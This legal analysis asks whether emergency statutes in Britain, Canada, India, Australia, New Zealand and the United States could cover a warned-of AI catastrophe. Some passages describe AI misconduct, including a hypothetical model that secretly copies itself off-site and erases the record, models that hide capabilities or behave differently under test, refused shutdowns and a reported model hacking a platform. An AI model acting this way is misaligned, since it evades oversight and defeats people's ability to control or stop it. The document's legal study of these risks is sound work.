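# Whether an anticipated AI catastrophe meets statutory definitions of an emergency

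## Emergency laws and the kinds of AI warning at issue

An emergency statute is a general law that gives the executive exceptional, temporary powers once a defined emergency exists or threatens. Governments wrote these laws with wars, fuel shortages, floods and epidemics in mind. It is unclear whether they would also cover a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence, especially before anyone has been harmed, when a government has only a warning. The warning might be a test result, a report of a model's behavior, or a letter from the model's developer. Whether such a warning is enough depends on the statute's trigger, the full set of conditions that must be met before the government may use emergency powers.

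### How an emergency statute works

The United Kingdom's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 shows the usual parts clearly. According to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Explanatory Notes*, the Act's predecessor, the Emergency Powers Act 1920, covered only interference with supplies such as food, water and fuel, or with transport, that deprived people of the "essentials of life". The floods and fuel shortages of 2000, the foot-and-mouth outbreak of 2001 and the September 11 attacks led to a government review and then to the new Act, according to *National Resilience*, a page from the Welsh emergency-planning body Gwent Prepared.

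Part 2 of the Act contains the emergency powers. It defines an emergency, roughly, as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. The monarch, on ministers' advice, can then make emergency regulations, which are temporary rules with the force of law. A senior minister may make them instead if waiting for the monarch would cause serious delay. Parliament votes on the regulations only after they are made.

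The maker of emergency regulations may include any measure they are satisfied is appropriate for dealing with the emergency, such as confiscating property without compensation, creating criminal offences or changing existing Acts of Parliament. Each provision must be proportionate to the part of the emergency it addresses, and none may amend the Human Rights Act or Part 2 itself. Ministers must lay the regulations before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Even approved regulations expire after 30 days, though ministers may then make new ones.

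The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026), a public consultation on the Act, sums up the conditions as a "triple lock": an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur; the measures are necessary and urgent; and they are appropriate and proportionate. When the consultation opened in July 2026, no government had ever used the Act's general emergency powers, even during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ministers had preferred laws written for particular sectors, such as energy or water. There is therefore no British practice showing how ministers or judges would read the definition in a real case, whether about AI or anything else.

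### A forecast flood

The usual argument for putting words like "threatens" and "about to occur" into a statute is that governments sometimes need to act before any damage occurs. Suppose forecasters expect a river to top a town's flood wall the next night. The town is still dry, but ministers want to requisition coaches, order people out of their homes and cut an embankment upstream so that the water spreads over farmland. If the law let them act only after damage, they would get these powers when the coaches could no longer get through.

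If hydrologists instead told the same ministers that the wall would probably fail at some point in the next twenty years, there would be no case for emergency powers, because Parliament would have time to pay for a higher wall or pass a law in the usual way. This would be true even if the eventual damage were just as bad and the prediction more certain than Monday's forecast. Ready Scotland, the official Scottish guidance on emergencies, says the powers are for situations where the government needs new powers and has no time to legislate normally.

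The British Act allows for future harm in two places. It defines an emergency as something that *threatens* damage, and under section 21, headed *Conditions for making emergency regulations*, an emergency need only be about to occur. In the dry town example, a minister could argue on Monday either that the swollen river is a threatening situation, so the emergency has begun, or that the flood is the emergency and is about to begin. The choice hardly matters for a river, but it matters a good deal for AI, because one person might say that the mere existence of a dangerous model is a threatening situation, and another might reply that nothing has happened yet.

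A loose definition of an emergency also has risks. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that fear of AI catastrophe could make it normal for US officials to invoke emergency powers before any actual emergency occurs. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, urged Congress to start tightening those powers generally. The concern is greatest for forecasts, since a government can nearly always find an expert who predicts disaster. If the definition does not distinguish a flood expected on Monday from one expected in twenty years, very little else will do so before the powers are used.

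### The questions in the trigger

A minister who wants to use the powers has to answer five questions, and a court reviewing the decision may have to consider the same ones.

- Is there an event or situation? The flood has a rising river. With AI the candidate might be a model sitting on a company's servers, or something the model did last week, or only the prospect that somebody will build such a model next year.
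- Is the harm of the right kind and size? Deaths and long power cuts are the easy cases. Mass unemployment, or a slow loss of human influence over important decisions, is much harder to fit.
- Is the harm close enough? Lawyers call this imminence, and people have read it as nearness in time, as near certainty, or as a last chance to act. For Monday's flood all these readings give the same answer. For AI they can come apart: once a model's files leak, nobody may be able to recall them, so the last chance to act could fall months before any damage.
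- What must the decision-maker believe, and on what evidence? The British test is that the maker of the regulations is "satisfied". Other statutes demand belief on reasonable grounds. This belief standard also affects deference, the weight a court gives to the government's own assessment.
- Is the power needed? If an existing law would do the job in time, or the company would switch the model off when asked, the case for emergency regulations is weak or absent.

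The British conditions must all be met, so on the face of the Act, even an enormous harm does not qualify unless an emergency has begun or is about to begin. This is a problem for one common argument about AI, that governments should act now because a modest probability of a colossal loss is a large expected loss. That may be a good argument for new legislation. To count under an emergency statute, however, the risk has to fit some word in the definition, most likely "threatens", since people do call a small chance of a huge disaster a threat.

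### Models, evaluations and loss of control

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Developers and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run evaluations, which are structured tests of what these models can do and how they behave. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) pointed out that early detection of danger relies on such tests and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. A river's level does not depend on whether a gauge is measuring it, but a model, they also noted, may behave differently under test than in use.

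Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. A House of Lords Library briefing, prepared for a debate in January 2026, describes a passive and an active route to it. In the passive route, people stop exercising real oversight, perhaps because the system's decisions are too fast or too opaque to follow, or because competitors are automating too. In the active route, the system undermines control, for example by hiding what it can do. The active route is more likely to produce an event with a clear date, such as an escape or a refused shutdown. Passive loss of control could develop gradually over years, with no single day when a minister could say the emergency began.

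Definitions of loss of control vary, which has legal consequences. Somani and colleagues count a failure of oversight as loss of control when it leads to "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". Proof that control has been lost is therefore also some evidence of harm under their definition, but not under the thinner definition above, which could be met by a model that nobody can stop but that does nothing more harmful than send spam.

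Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions of loss of control and found no agreed one. Some writers require that there be no clear path to regaining control, while others allow for recovery. Stix and colleagues proposed three degrees. "Deviation" covers harm that is fairly easy to contain and falls below the economic threshold US agencies use to identify national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction.

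Most deviations would probably fall outside an emergency statute because they would not cause serious damage. The bounded cases look most like the disasters that legislators had in mind. In the strict cases, no government would be left to respond afterwards, so a power that became available only once the harm had arrived would be useless. Any legal protection against that outcome has to come from statutory wording that covers future harm. Stix and colleagues also worried that the lack of a workable definition could encourage false alarms over incidents that fall well short of loss of control.

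### Three kinds of warning

A capability finding is a test result showing that a model can do something dangerous. For example, a government laboratory might give an unreleased model a replica of the software that runs a city's water treatment works. Within a day, and without help, the model might find an unknown flaw and use it to take over the chemical dosing. No real waterworks would have been damaged, and the model would still be inside the laboratory. The finding would be solid evidence of what the model can do, but weak evidence of whether or when it will do so, either at someone's direction or unprompted.

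Concerning behaviour is something a model did, in testing or in use, that suggests it may act against its operators' intentions. Suppose a company sets a model to tidy up its internal databases, and the model copies its own files to a rented server and deletes the record of the transfer. Engineers find the copy two days later and erase it. This event at least has a date and a place, but its meaning is unclear. The copying might be the first sign of a system that will resist control, or it might be a badly executed backup by a model that learned bad practices from its training data. Because the engineers have already erased the copy, a minister would also have to explain what emergency remains.

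A developer warning is a statement by an AI company or its staff that its systems, or the field's, may cause catastrophe. For example, a chief executive might write to the prime minister that the company's next model will finish training in six weeks, that its own researchers doubt they can control it, and that rivals are close behind. The writer knows more about the model than almost anyone in government, but may also have commercial reasons to talk up the product or to want competitors slowed down. Real warnings from developers are no longer rare. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), published in September, described the industry's warnings as increasingly urgent. Most of them concern AI in general over an unspecified period, so they are more like a forecast of a flood sometime in the next twenty years than a forecast of one on Monday. The hypothetical letter is a stronger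 warning because it specifies a model and a date.

In practice, these kinds of warning overlap. A company's letter may rest on a capability finding that it has not published, and a minister would then want to see the tests as well as the letter. Experts have not settled how much evidence of any kind should be enough. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when even an actual loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

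### Political and legal declarations

*Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, told the US Senate on 2 December 2026 that "in my view AI is a national emergency". The speech had no legal effect. Only the president can formally declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act, and the Senate held no vote afterwards. Sanders asked Congress to pass a bill that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The bill had not progressed since it went to a Senate committee in September.

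Sanders's speech was a political declaration that used the word "emergency" to demand attention and new legislation. A legal declaration comes from the office-holder named in the statute, follows the statute's procedure and opens specific powers. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reported that Sanders listed dangers to jobs, privacy, democracy, children's emotional well-being and humanity's future, allowed that the experts' fears might be misplaced, and preferred to be "safe than sorry". A legislator may vote for a bill on that basis, but a British minister who said the same would have trouble claiming to be satisfied that an emergency was about to occur.

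As of 5 December 2026, no government or court is known to have applied a general emergency statute to an AI system because of what the system had done or might do. In August 2023, President Joe Biden declared a national emergency that involved AI, but its purpose was to restrict American investment in certain Chinese technology companies, not to respond to a dangerous model.

Politicians have mostly sought new powers instead. After an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, members of Congress from both parties proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would make leading AI firms build a shutdown switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order its use (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order to explore a "kill switch" at state level (AFP, 2026, *California governor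 signs order to explore AI 'kill switch'*). These measures do not prove that existing emergency statutes could not cover AI, since legislators often write a new power because the old one is uncertain or slow, or because they want credit for acting.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) asks whether American officials could cut off the electricity to an AI system that its deployer could no longer control. It finds that no federal or state authority had a way to do this both quickly and lawfully. This finding concerns the means of shutdown, so a president might have every ground for declaring an emergency and still lack a fast, lawful way to turn off the power. But it also bears on the definition of an emergency, because if a lawful shutdown takes weeks, the government would have to begin it weeks before the harm, when it may have nothing to go on except a warning.

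## How the statutes word the definition

The wording of an emergency statute determines whether a government may act on a warning alone. Some statutes require that damage has already happened, while others require only that an emergency is about to occur, is likely to occur or may occur.

### The United Kingdom

The British definition of an emergency, in section 19 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, covers an "event or situation which threatens serious damage". Under the next subsection, something threatens damage to human welfare "only if it involves, causes or may cause" one of eight listed harms, such as loss of life, damage to property or disruption of the energy supply.

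The words "only if" mean that an event must meet at least one item on this list, but meeting one is not enough. A model that may cause deaths satisfies the second subsection, but a minister must still show that it threatens *serious* damage under the first, as the *Commentary on Sections* in the Act's explanatory notes confirms. A conceivable accident is therefore not automatically an emergency. The Act does not define "threatens" or give a figure for how probable the damage must be.

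Under section 21, this emergency must at least be "about to occur". Because the emergency is itself only a threat of damage, the Act contains two layers of anticipation. Suppose a company will finish training a dangerous model in two weeks. Ministers could argue that a threatening situation is about to occur, because the finished model will be one, even if any deaths are months away. An opponent would reply that Parliament cannot have meant to allow a forecast based on another forecast, and that the damage must be close as well. The ministers have the slightly better reading of the text, since section 21 applies "about to occur" to the emergency and not to the damage. They would still have to show that a finished model, or a warning about one, is a "situation".

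Other parts of the Act suggest that "about to occur" is a demanding test. Part 1, which requires councils and emergency services to plan ahead, refers to an emergency that "occurs or is likely to occur", while Part 2, which contains the emergency powers, uses "about to occur". Judges usually presume that Parliament means different things when it uses different words in the same Act. On that presumption, a finding that an AI disaster is likely at some point would give councils a reason to plan and to warn the public, but would not be enough for emergency regulations.

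Location is less of an obstacle, because under section 19 the event or situation may be inside or outside the United Kingdom. A model on servers in Oregon could therefore qualify if it threatened serious damage in Britain.

### Where "about to occur" came from

The phrase comes from an amendment to the Emergency Powers Act 1920. Parliament passed the original Act during a confrontation with the coal miners, and it let the Crown proclaim an emergency if "any action has been taken or is immediately threatened by any persons" on a scale large enough to deprive the community of the essentials of life. This wording described a strike and required people to act or threaten to act, so it would not have covered a storm or, on the face of it, a machine acting on nobody's instructions.

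The Emergency Powers Act 1964 replaced those words, so that the Crown had to find that "there have occurred, or are about to occur, events of such a nature" as to have the same effect. The main change was to the causes covered, since "events" includes natural disasters and epidemics as well as strikes. The change in timing, from "immediately threatened" to "about to occur", looks small, and nothing in it suggests that Parliament wanted ministers to act much earlier than before. British drafters had used similar language in wartime. Mazarelo (2010), in *Emergency Legislation in the United Kingdom*, quotes a 1940 Act that provided for special courts in the event of "recent or immediately apprehended enemy action".

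This history supports reading "about to occur" to mean something close to "immediately". It gives weaker support to the argument against stacking forecasts, because the older law also stacked two. The events had to be about to occur, and they had to be "calculated" to deprive people of essentials, which in older legal English meant likely to do so. The 2004 Act kept this structure but loosened the second requirement from "calculated" to "threatens".

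The present definition was developed in 2003 and 2004, and Mazarelo notes that it was controversial. The government's draft bill covered an event or situation presenting a "serious threat" to several things, including political, administrative or economic stability. After criticism from a joint committee of both Houses, the government removed stability from the list and changed the wording to "threatens serious damage". A gradual loss of human influence over government and the economy to AI would have fitted the deleted words better than any that remain. A "serious threat" might also have meant a probable one, whereas "serious" in the Act describes only the damage. That leaves more room to argue that a small chance of an enormous disaster is a threat of serious damage, although the disaster, or the situation that threatens it, must still be about to occur.

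The 2004 Act also abolished the separate proclamation. Instead, whoever makes emergency regulations begins them with a statement that specifies the nature of the emergency and declares that the conditions are met. The *Commentary on Sections* calls the statement "symbolic" and traces it partly to the 1920 procedure. In an AI case, a minister would still have to write down what the emergency was and could not rely on general alarm.

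### Canada and India

To count as an emergency under Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988), a situation must meet a general definition and fit one of four specific types. The general definition requires an "urgent and critical situation of a temporary nature" that either seriously endangers Canadians and exceeds what a province can handle, or seriously threatens the government's ability to preserve the country's sovereignty, security and territorial integrity. In either case, it must also be a situation that cannot be dealt with effectively under any other federal law.

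The public welfare emergency is the type that best fits a technological disaster. It must be caused by a "real or imminent" natural phenomenon, disease, accident or pollution, and must be one that "results or may result in" danger to life or property, social disruption or a breakdown in essential supplies. The federal cabinet must believe, on reasonable grounds, that the emergency "exists". The cause may therefore be imminent and the harm uncertain, but the emergency itself must be present. A flood expected tomorrow can qualify because it has already created an urgent situation. It is much harder to argue that a model a company may build next year has done the same.

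The definition of a war emergency also covers armed conflict that is "real or imminent", as quoted in the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Emergencies Act* (2022). The definition of a public order emergency does not include that phrase. Such an emergency "arises from threats to the security of Canada", a term the Act takes from the statute governing the country's intelligence service. That statute's definition centres on espionage, foreign interference and political violence, so it could cover a group at a fairly early stage of planning an attack with AI, but it fits a malfunctioning system poorly.

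The situation must be temporary, so the definition could oddly exclude the worst cases of loss of control, which would be permanent. A government lawyer would probably answer that the relevant situation is the short period in which people can still prevent the loss of control. That answer is reasonable, but it only works if the government acts before control is lost.

India's Disaster Management Act 2005 defines a disaster more strictly, though its powers are looser. Under the Act, a disaster is a catastrophe, mishap, calamity or grave occurrence, including one with man-made causes, "which results in" substantial loss of life, human suffering, or damage to property or the environment, and which is beyond the coping capacity of the affected community. The definition does not include "may result", so on the ordinary meaning of the words, even an alarming finding about an AI system's capabilities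 is not a disaster.

Several of the Act's powers, however, apply to "any threatening disaster situation or disaster". The authorities can therefore use those powers before harm has resulted, even though there is no "disaster" until it has. The Act does not define a threatening disaster situation. In March 2020, when India had recorded about ten COVID-19 deaths, the national disaster authority and the home ministry used the Act to impose a nationwide lockdown. This is some evidence that officials read the Act as allowing early action. But the epidemic was already spreading, so the lockdown is little guide to whether the Act covers a danger seen only in a laboratory's test results.

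### Australia and New Zealand

Australia had no general national emergency statute until the *National Emergency Declaration Act 2020*. Earlier that year, the legal blog Australian Emergency Law had suggested three situations that would amount to a true national disaster, all about the disaster's scale or which level of government should handle it, whereas the Act also addresses timing. The blog's *Federal Parliament passes the National Emergency Declaration Bill 2020* (2020) quotes section 11, under which the Governor-General, on the prime minister's advice, may declare an emergency that "has recently occurred, is occurring or is likely to occur". The emergency must also have caused, be causing or be likely to cause nationally significant harm.

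The Act's outline does not require harm to be under way, though it is easy to misread that way. Its example is an emergency that "is causing harm", but the word "including" before the example allows for other cases, and the operative provision is section 11.

"Likely" concerns probability and sets no date. If experts agreed that an AI disaster would probably happen within five years, the literal words would cover it, while the British "about to occur" would not. A ten per cent chance of disaster next week, however, might not qualify. Australian courts have read "likely" in other statutes sometimes as more probable than not and sometimes as a real chance, and the second reading would cover many more AI warnings. The Act does not define "emergency", so a court could exclude the five-year forecast by relying on the word's ordinary sense, which suggests urgency.

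New Zealand's *Civil Defence Emergency Management Act 2002* went further, defining an emergency as a situation resulting from "any happening, whether natural or otherwise", including technological failure, that "causes or may cause" death, injury, illness or distress or in any way endangers public safety. The situation also had to be one the emergency services could not deal with, or one that otherwise needed a significant, coordinated response under the Act. The minister could declare a state of national emergency if it appeared that an emergency "has occurred or may occur".

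That Act is no longer current law. The bill to replace it received royal assent on 2 September 2026 (New Zealand Parliament, *Emergency Management Bill (No 2)*, 2026) and became the Emergency Management Act 2026. Selwyn District Council's *Emergency Management Act* notes that the new Act came into force that month, with some parts to follow later. The version of the bill that the Governance and Administration Committee sent back to Parliament (*Emergency Management Bill (No 2)*, 2026) kept "may cause", "technological failure" and "has occurred or may occur".

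Of the general statutes here, this one has the wording most favourable to the argument from expected loss. A minister need only consider that an emergency may occur and that, if it did, it would probably be too much for regional bodies. An unlikely but enormous AI disaster seems to meet both conditions. The main limit is the definition of an emergency, which covers only situations that require a significant and coordinated response under the Act. A danger twenty years away would not require one yet. Both Acts also allow caution under scientific uncertainty, but only for people making or carrying out emergency plans, so the provision does not expressly cover the minister's decision to declare an emergency.

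New Zealand's newest emergency power is much weaker than those available under a full state of emergency, yet it requires a more imminent threat. The New Zealand National Party's *Changes to emergency management legislation* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the emergency management minister, Mark Mitchell, announced an amendment to let regional committees clear debris and open river mouths in the days before severe weather. Selwyn District Council describes the result as a power to decide on precautionary works when an emergency is "imminent", before any declaration. A full declaration needs only an emergency that "may occur", and New Zealand authorities do declare early. Jon Mitchell, an emergency management specialist, told RNZ (2026) that this was partly because weather forecasts had improved and partly because officials had become more willing to act before the event. AI has no forecasting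 service with a comparable record.

### The United States

The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 does not define an emergency. An earlier draft had a general test based on the defence of the Constitution and the safety or well-being of the people. A Senate committee removed it, partly because members feared that its vague wording might give the president new authority. The committee left any test to the individual statutes that grant emergency powers, and the president must name the statutes to be used.

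The most frequently used statute is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets the president restrict transactions and freeze assets. It requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States", but it need not be imminent. Presidents have renewed the first IEEPA emergency, declared over Iran in 1979, every year for more than four decades. Biden also used the Act in 2023 to declare an emergency over investment in Chinese technology. The threat he identified was other countries' progress in sensitive technologies, including AI, rather than any attack.

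The limit on the threat's source is more of a problem for AI. If a California company builds a dangerous model and runs it in Texas, the threat is domestic on any ordinary reading. It is easier to argue that the threat has a foreign source if a foreign state steals the model's files or copies start running on servers abroad, but by then it may be too late to contain the model.

The Stafford Act, the main federal disaster relief law, has two definitions. A "major disaster" is a natural catastrophe, or a fire, flood or explosion from any cause, that "causes damage" severe enough to warrant major federal aid. An "emergency" is any occasion on which the president determines that states need federal help to protect lives and property, or "to lessen or avert the threat of a catastrophe". President George W. Bush declared an emergency in Louisiana under the second definition on 27 August 2005, two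 days before Hurricane Katrina made landfall there. The second definition would cover an AI catastrophe, since it is not limited to particular causes. But the Act mostly provides money, supplies and staff to states, and a declaration would not in itself let anyone order a company to switch off a model.

Two American health laws cover future emergencies much more explicitly. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 protects the makers and users of vaccines, drugs and medical devices from most lawsuits. The health secretary can grant this protection during a public health emergency, or on finding a "credible risk" that a disease or other threat to health "may in the future constitute such an emergency". A separate law lets the Food and Drug Administration authorise the emergency use of unapproved medical products once officials find an emergency or a "significant potential"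 for one. In April 2013 the health secretary made such a finding about H7N9 bird flu, a few weeks after China reported the first human infections and before anyone in the United States had caught it. This allowed the use of new diagnostic tests.

A finding that a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, for example, could matter under these laws. An official might then see a credible risk of a future epidemic, but the legal consequence would be easier access to vaccines and tests, not control over the model. Because Congress wrote a test for future emergencies into these laws, a court may be reluctant to read one into other statutes that refer only to an existing emergency.

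### The wordings compared

The table runs from the statutes that reach least far into the future to those that reach furthest.

| Statute | Key words | Must it be near in time? | How probable must it be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Stafford Act, major disaster | "causes damage" | It has already happened | Certain |
| India, Disaster Management Act | "results in"; some powers also cover a "threatening disaster situation" | A disaster has already happened; no limit for a threatening situation | Not stated for a threatening situation |
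| Canada, public welfare emergency | "real or imminent"; "results or may result in" | Yes, for the cause | The harm "may" result |
| UK, Civil Contingencies Act | "about to occur"; "threatens serious damage" | Yes, for the emergency | Not stated |
| US IEEPA | "unusual and extraordinary threat" | The threat must exist; the harm may come later | Not stated |
| US Stafford Act, emergency | "avert the threat of a catastrophe" | The need for help must exist; the harm may come later | Not stated |
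| Australia, National Emergency Declaration Act | "likely to occur" | No limit stated | Likely |
| US emergency drug authorisation | "significant potential" | No limit stated | A significant potential |
| New Zealand, 2002 Act and its replacement bill | "may occur" | No limit stated | Possible |
| US PREP Act | "credible risk"; "may in the future" | No | A credible risk |

The order is partly a matter of judgement because the statutes use different criteria. The British and Canadian phrases are mainly about time and the Australian one is about probability, while New Zealand's sets no clear minimum for either. Suppose one group of experts puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15 per cent within a month, and another puts it at 90 per cent within ten years. A British minister could argue that the first forecast qualifies because a threatening situation has already begun. The same forecast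 would be doubtful in Australia unless "likely" means only a real chance. The second forecast fits the literal Australian words better than the British ones. Both forecasts would pass New Zealand's "may occur" test, but it would still be open to argument whether either required an emergency response now.

The strength of the powers probably explains some of these differences. The American health laws can apply well before an emergency because they mostly remove legal obstacles for people who want to make or use medicines. The British Act gives ministers far more drastic powers, so there is more reason to make them wait. New Zealand is an exception, since a declaration there gives powers to evacuate buildings and requisition property. Its safeguard is that a state of emergency expires after seven days, although the minister can extend it any number of times.

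## Whether a warning is an event and the harm is of a listed kind

Wording that covers future harm helps a government only if there is something for it to apply to. Under the British Act, a minister must name an "event or situation" and show that it threatens serious harm of a listed kind. Canadian and American statutes also limit what may have caused the danger, which excludes some AI dangers, however large.

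### What the event or situation would be

In the hypothetical laboratory test, a model took over a replica of a city's water treatment works. The test was an event, but it threatened nobody. Any threat to the water supply comes from the model, which would be just as capable if nobody had tested it. A badly built replica might also produce a finding when there is no danger. A capability finding or a developer warning is therefore evidence of a situation, much as a gauge reading is evidence of a high river.

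The distinction matters for the statement that must open any emergency regulations. The minister would need to describe the model, who holds it and how it could cause damage, because citing "the laboratory's report of Tuesday" would identify only a document.

A warning occasionally creates a situation of its own. Suppose a chief executive warned in a leaked letter that a new model could empty bank accounts, and people rushed to withdraw their savings. The run on the banks would threaten the supply of money whether or not the warning was true.

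The existence of a dangerous model is a better candidate, since "situation" can cover a state of affairs with no clear beginning. However, societies keep many dangerous things under guard without calling them emergencies. In a House of Lords debate on 19 October 2004 (Hansard, 2004), Lord Stoddart said that nuclear power stations "constitute a threat should anything go wrong". He was arguing that governments should already have ordinary powers to deal with such accidents. A dangerous model on well-guarded servers is in much the same position. Ministers would have a stronger case if they defined the situation as the model plus some weakness around it. For example, the company might be unable to stop thieves copying the files, or its engineers might doubt that they can shut the model down.

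Training is harder to treat as the event, because a half-trained model usually cannot yet do the damage, so the argument depends on what the finished model will be like. A release is easier because it has a date. If a company plans to publish a model's files next Thursday, and tests show that the model could help an amateur make a virus, ministers can point to a coming event after which nobody could recall the copies. A breach is the simplest candidate, because a theft or an escape is an event in the ordinary sense. It also leaves copies in unknown hands, a situation that lasts until someone finds them all.

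The event itself can be minor. Lord Avebury, who wanted a tighter definition, complained in the same Lords debate that it "need not be of any particular seriousness" so long as its possible consequences were serious. An odd entry in a company's server logs could therefore be the event if it really threatened serious damage.

### The argument that the emergency is already occurring

The best textual argument for early action under the British Act combines two sections. Section 19 defines an emergency to include a situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare, and section 21 allows regulations when an emergency "is occurring". Read together, the sections let ministers act when a situation that threatens serious damage is occurring. If thieves have stolen a model that can shut down power stations, such a situation exists now, even though the stations are still running. Ministers would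 then not need to rely on the words "about to occur" in section 21.

Other parts of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* support this reading. Regulations may aim at "preventing, controlling or mitigating an aspect or effect of the emergency", which suggests that damage is an effect of the emergency and may come after it has begun. A senior minister may make regulations in place of the monarch to avoid "serious delay", which the Act defines as delay that might cause serious damage or seriously obstruct its prevention. That definition would make little sense if damage always had to occur before an emergency could exist.

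The ministers who took the bill through Parliament also gave examples in which the harm came later. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 18* (2004) reproduces a Commons committee debate in which Fiona Mactaggart, a Home Office minister, imagined a biological agent that caused birth defects. The harm would not appear for nine months, but the government might have to act at once. In the Lords, her colleague Baroness Scotland wanted the list of harms to include transport failures so that ministers could act if the whole London Underground stopped, without waiting until the stranded crowds faced another listed danger.

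One objection is that this reading makes "about to occur" almost redundant. Judges presume that Parliament does not add words for nothing, and if every threatening situation is already an emergency, it is hard to find one that is only about to begin. A fuel strike called for Monday, for example, is arguably already a threatening situation on the Friday before. The phrase would still matter where, for example, a company has not yet released a model and the danger will start only when it does. The overlap may also be left over from the 1964 Act, since the 2004 drafters kept its phrase but widened the definition to include threats. The objection therefore weakens the argument for early action but does not defeat it.

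A more serious objection is that the argument would turn every standing risk into an emergency. A town on a flood plain is always in a situation that may cause loss of life. Yet section 2 requires councils to assess "the risk of an emergency occurring", which assumes that a risk of an emergency is not yet an emergency. Lord Avebury raised a version of this problem in October 2004, when he called the loss of biodiversity an existing threat of severe damage. Baroness Scotland replied that emergency powers would be neither necessary nor proportionate for dealing with it, but did not say that it fell outside the definition. Mactaggart had similarly said in the Commons that the definition was about the type of event and that the need for action dealt with questions of degree.

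Lord Lucas, a Conservative peer, thought this defence failed, according to Hansard (2004) for 9 November. He objected that under the later conditions, the emergency is taken for granted. Ministers must show that a measure is in proportion to an "aspect or effect of the emergency", but by then nobody asks how likely the emergency was to do damage. Almost any measure is proportionate to an asteroid strike if one assumes the asteroid will hit. Lucas proposed that an event should have to "seriously threaten" human welfare. Baroness Scotland disagreed. She said that any decision would rest on a reasonable assessment of likelihood and consequences, but that the potential consequences must ultimately be the trigger.

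The government had briefly used similar words itself. On 14 October the Lords voted 33 to 21 for a government amendment covering war or terrorism that "seriously threatens" national security, as UK Parliament's *Civil Contingencies Bill* (2004) records. By the time the bill became law, this too had changed to "threatens serious damage". Parliament therefore dropped wording that would have required a serious threat as well as serious damage.

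Lucas was probably right about proportionality but less so about the conditions as a whole. A standing risk seldom creates an urgent need for new rules, since Parliament has time to legislate. This reasoning works for biodiversity and flood plains but less well for AI, where a danger could persist for a year and still turn into a disaster on any given day.

A court could avoid the problem by giving more weight to the word "occurring", which people normally use for something that has started. They would not use it for the general progress of AI, or for the chance that somebody will eventually build an uncontrollable model, but they might well use it for a particular theft, or for a company's discovery that it can no longer stop a particular model. On this reading, which seems the most sensible, ministers have a good argument for early action if they can identify a specific model and a recent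 change for the worse, but a poor one if they have only a letter about the future of the technology. The ministerial statements of 2004 might lead a court to a wider reading, but British judges consult such statements only when the text is ambiguous and the statement is clear.

### Limits on what caused the danger

Under the British Act, an event that threatens human welfare or the environment can be natural, accidental or deliberate, so it does not matter whether a person or a model starts it. Since the October amendment, however, the national security part of the definition has covered only war and terrorism. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, terrorism must serve a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. A model that copied defence secrets because of a flaw in its training would probably not meet that test, so ministers would have to show instead that the leak threatened lives or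 essential services.

Canada's closed list of causes for a public welfare emergency is more restrictive. It contains only natural phenomena, disease, pollution and "accident". If a model escapes its operators' control and damages a power network, a lawyer could fairly call that an accident because nobody intended it, even if the model was in some sense pursuing a goal. If a criminal gang uses the same model to attack the network, the damage is deliberate and therefore not an accident.

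The gang's attack might qualify as a public order emergency, but only if it was a threat to the security of Canada. Serious violence counts as such a threat if it has a political, religious or ideological aim. An attack by a gang that only wanted a ransom could fit neither type of emergency, unless a court was willing to call it sabotage. Whether the powers are available could therefore depend on who was behind an attack and why, which is often unknown in the first days. A deliberately released virus is an easier case because the Act's list includes "disease" without specifying how it must start.

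Although "real or imminent" covers an accident that has not happened yet, a dangerous model on a server is not itself an accident. Ministers would have to specify the accident they expected, such as the model escaping during a test next week.

None of these general statutes names AI as a cause, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) points out that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" beside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The list covers areas that need monitoring and prevention. An AI incident can therefore be the right kind of danger, but the list doesn't specify when one becomes an emergency.

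### The foreign-source requirement

To use IEEPA, the American economic emergency statute, against a model built and run by a domestic laboratory, a president would have to find a foreign source for the threat. This would be easiest if a foreign government were trying to steal the model, or if foreign customers were using it to prepare cyberattacks. A harder argument to make is that competition from Chinese developers is forcing American ones to cut corners on safety. But that describes a foreign influence on a domestic threat, which the word "source" does not easily cover.

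American presidents have declared emergencies over technology, but the threats they named came from abroad. In April 2015 President Barack Obama declared one over "significant malicious cyber-enabled activities". In October 2023 President Joe Biden told Congress that his new executive order on AI took further steps to deal with that emergency. The order provided for records and reports on foreign users of American cloud computing services, including those who trained large AI models that could be useful in cyberattacks.

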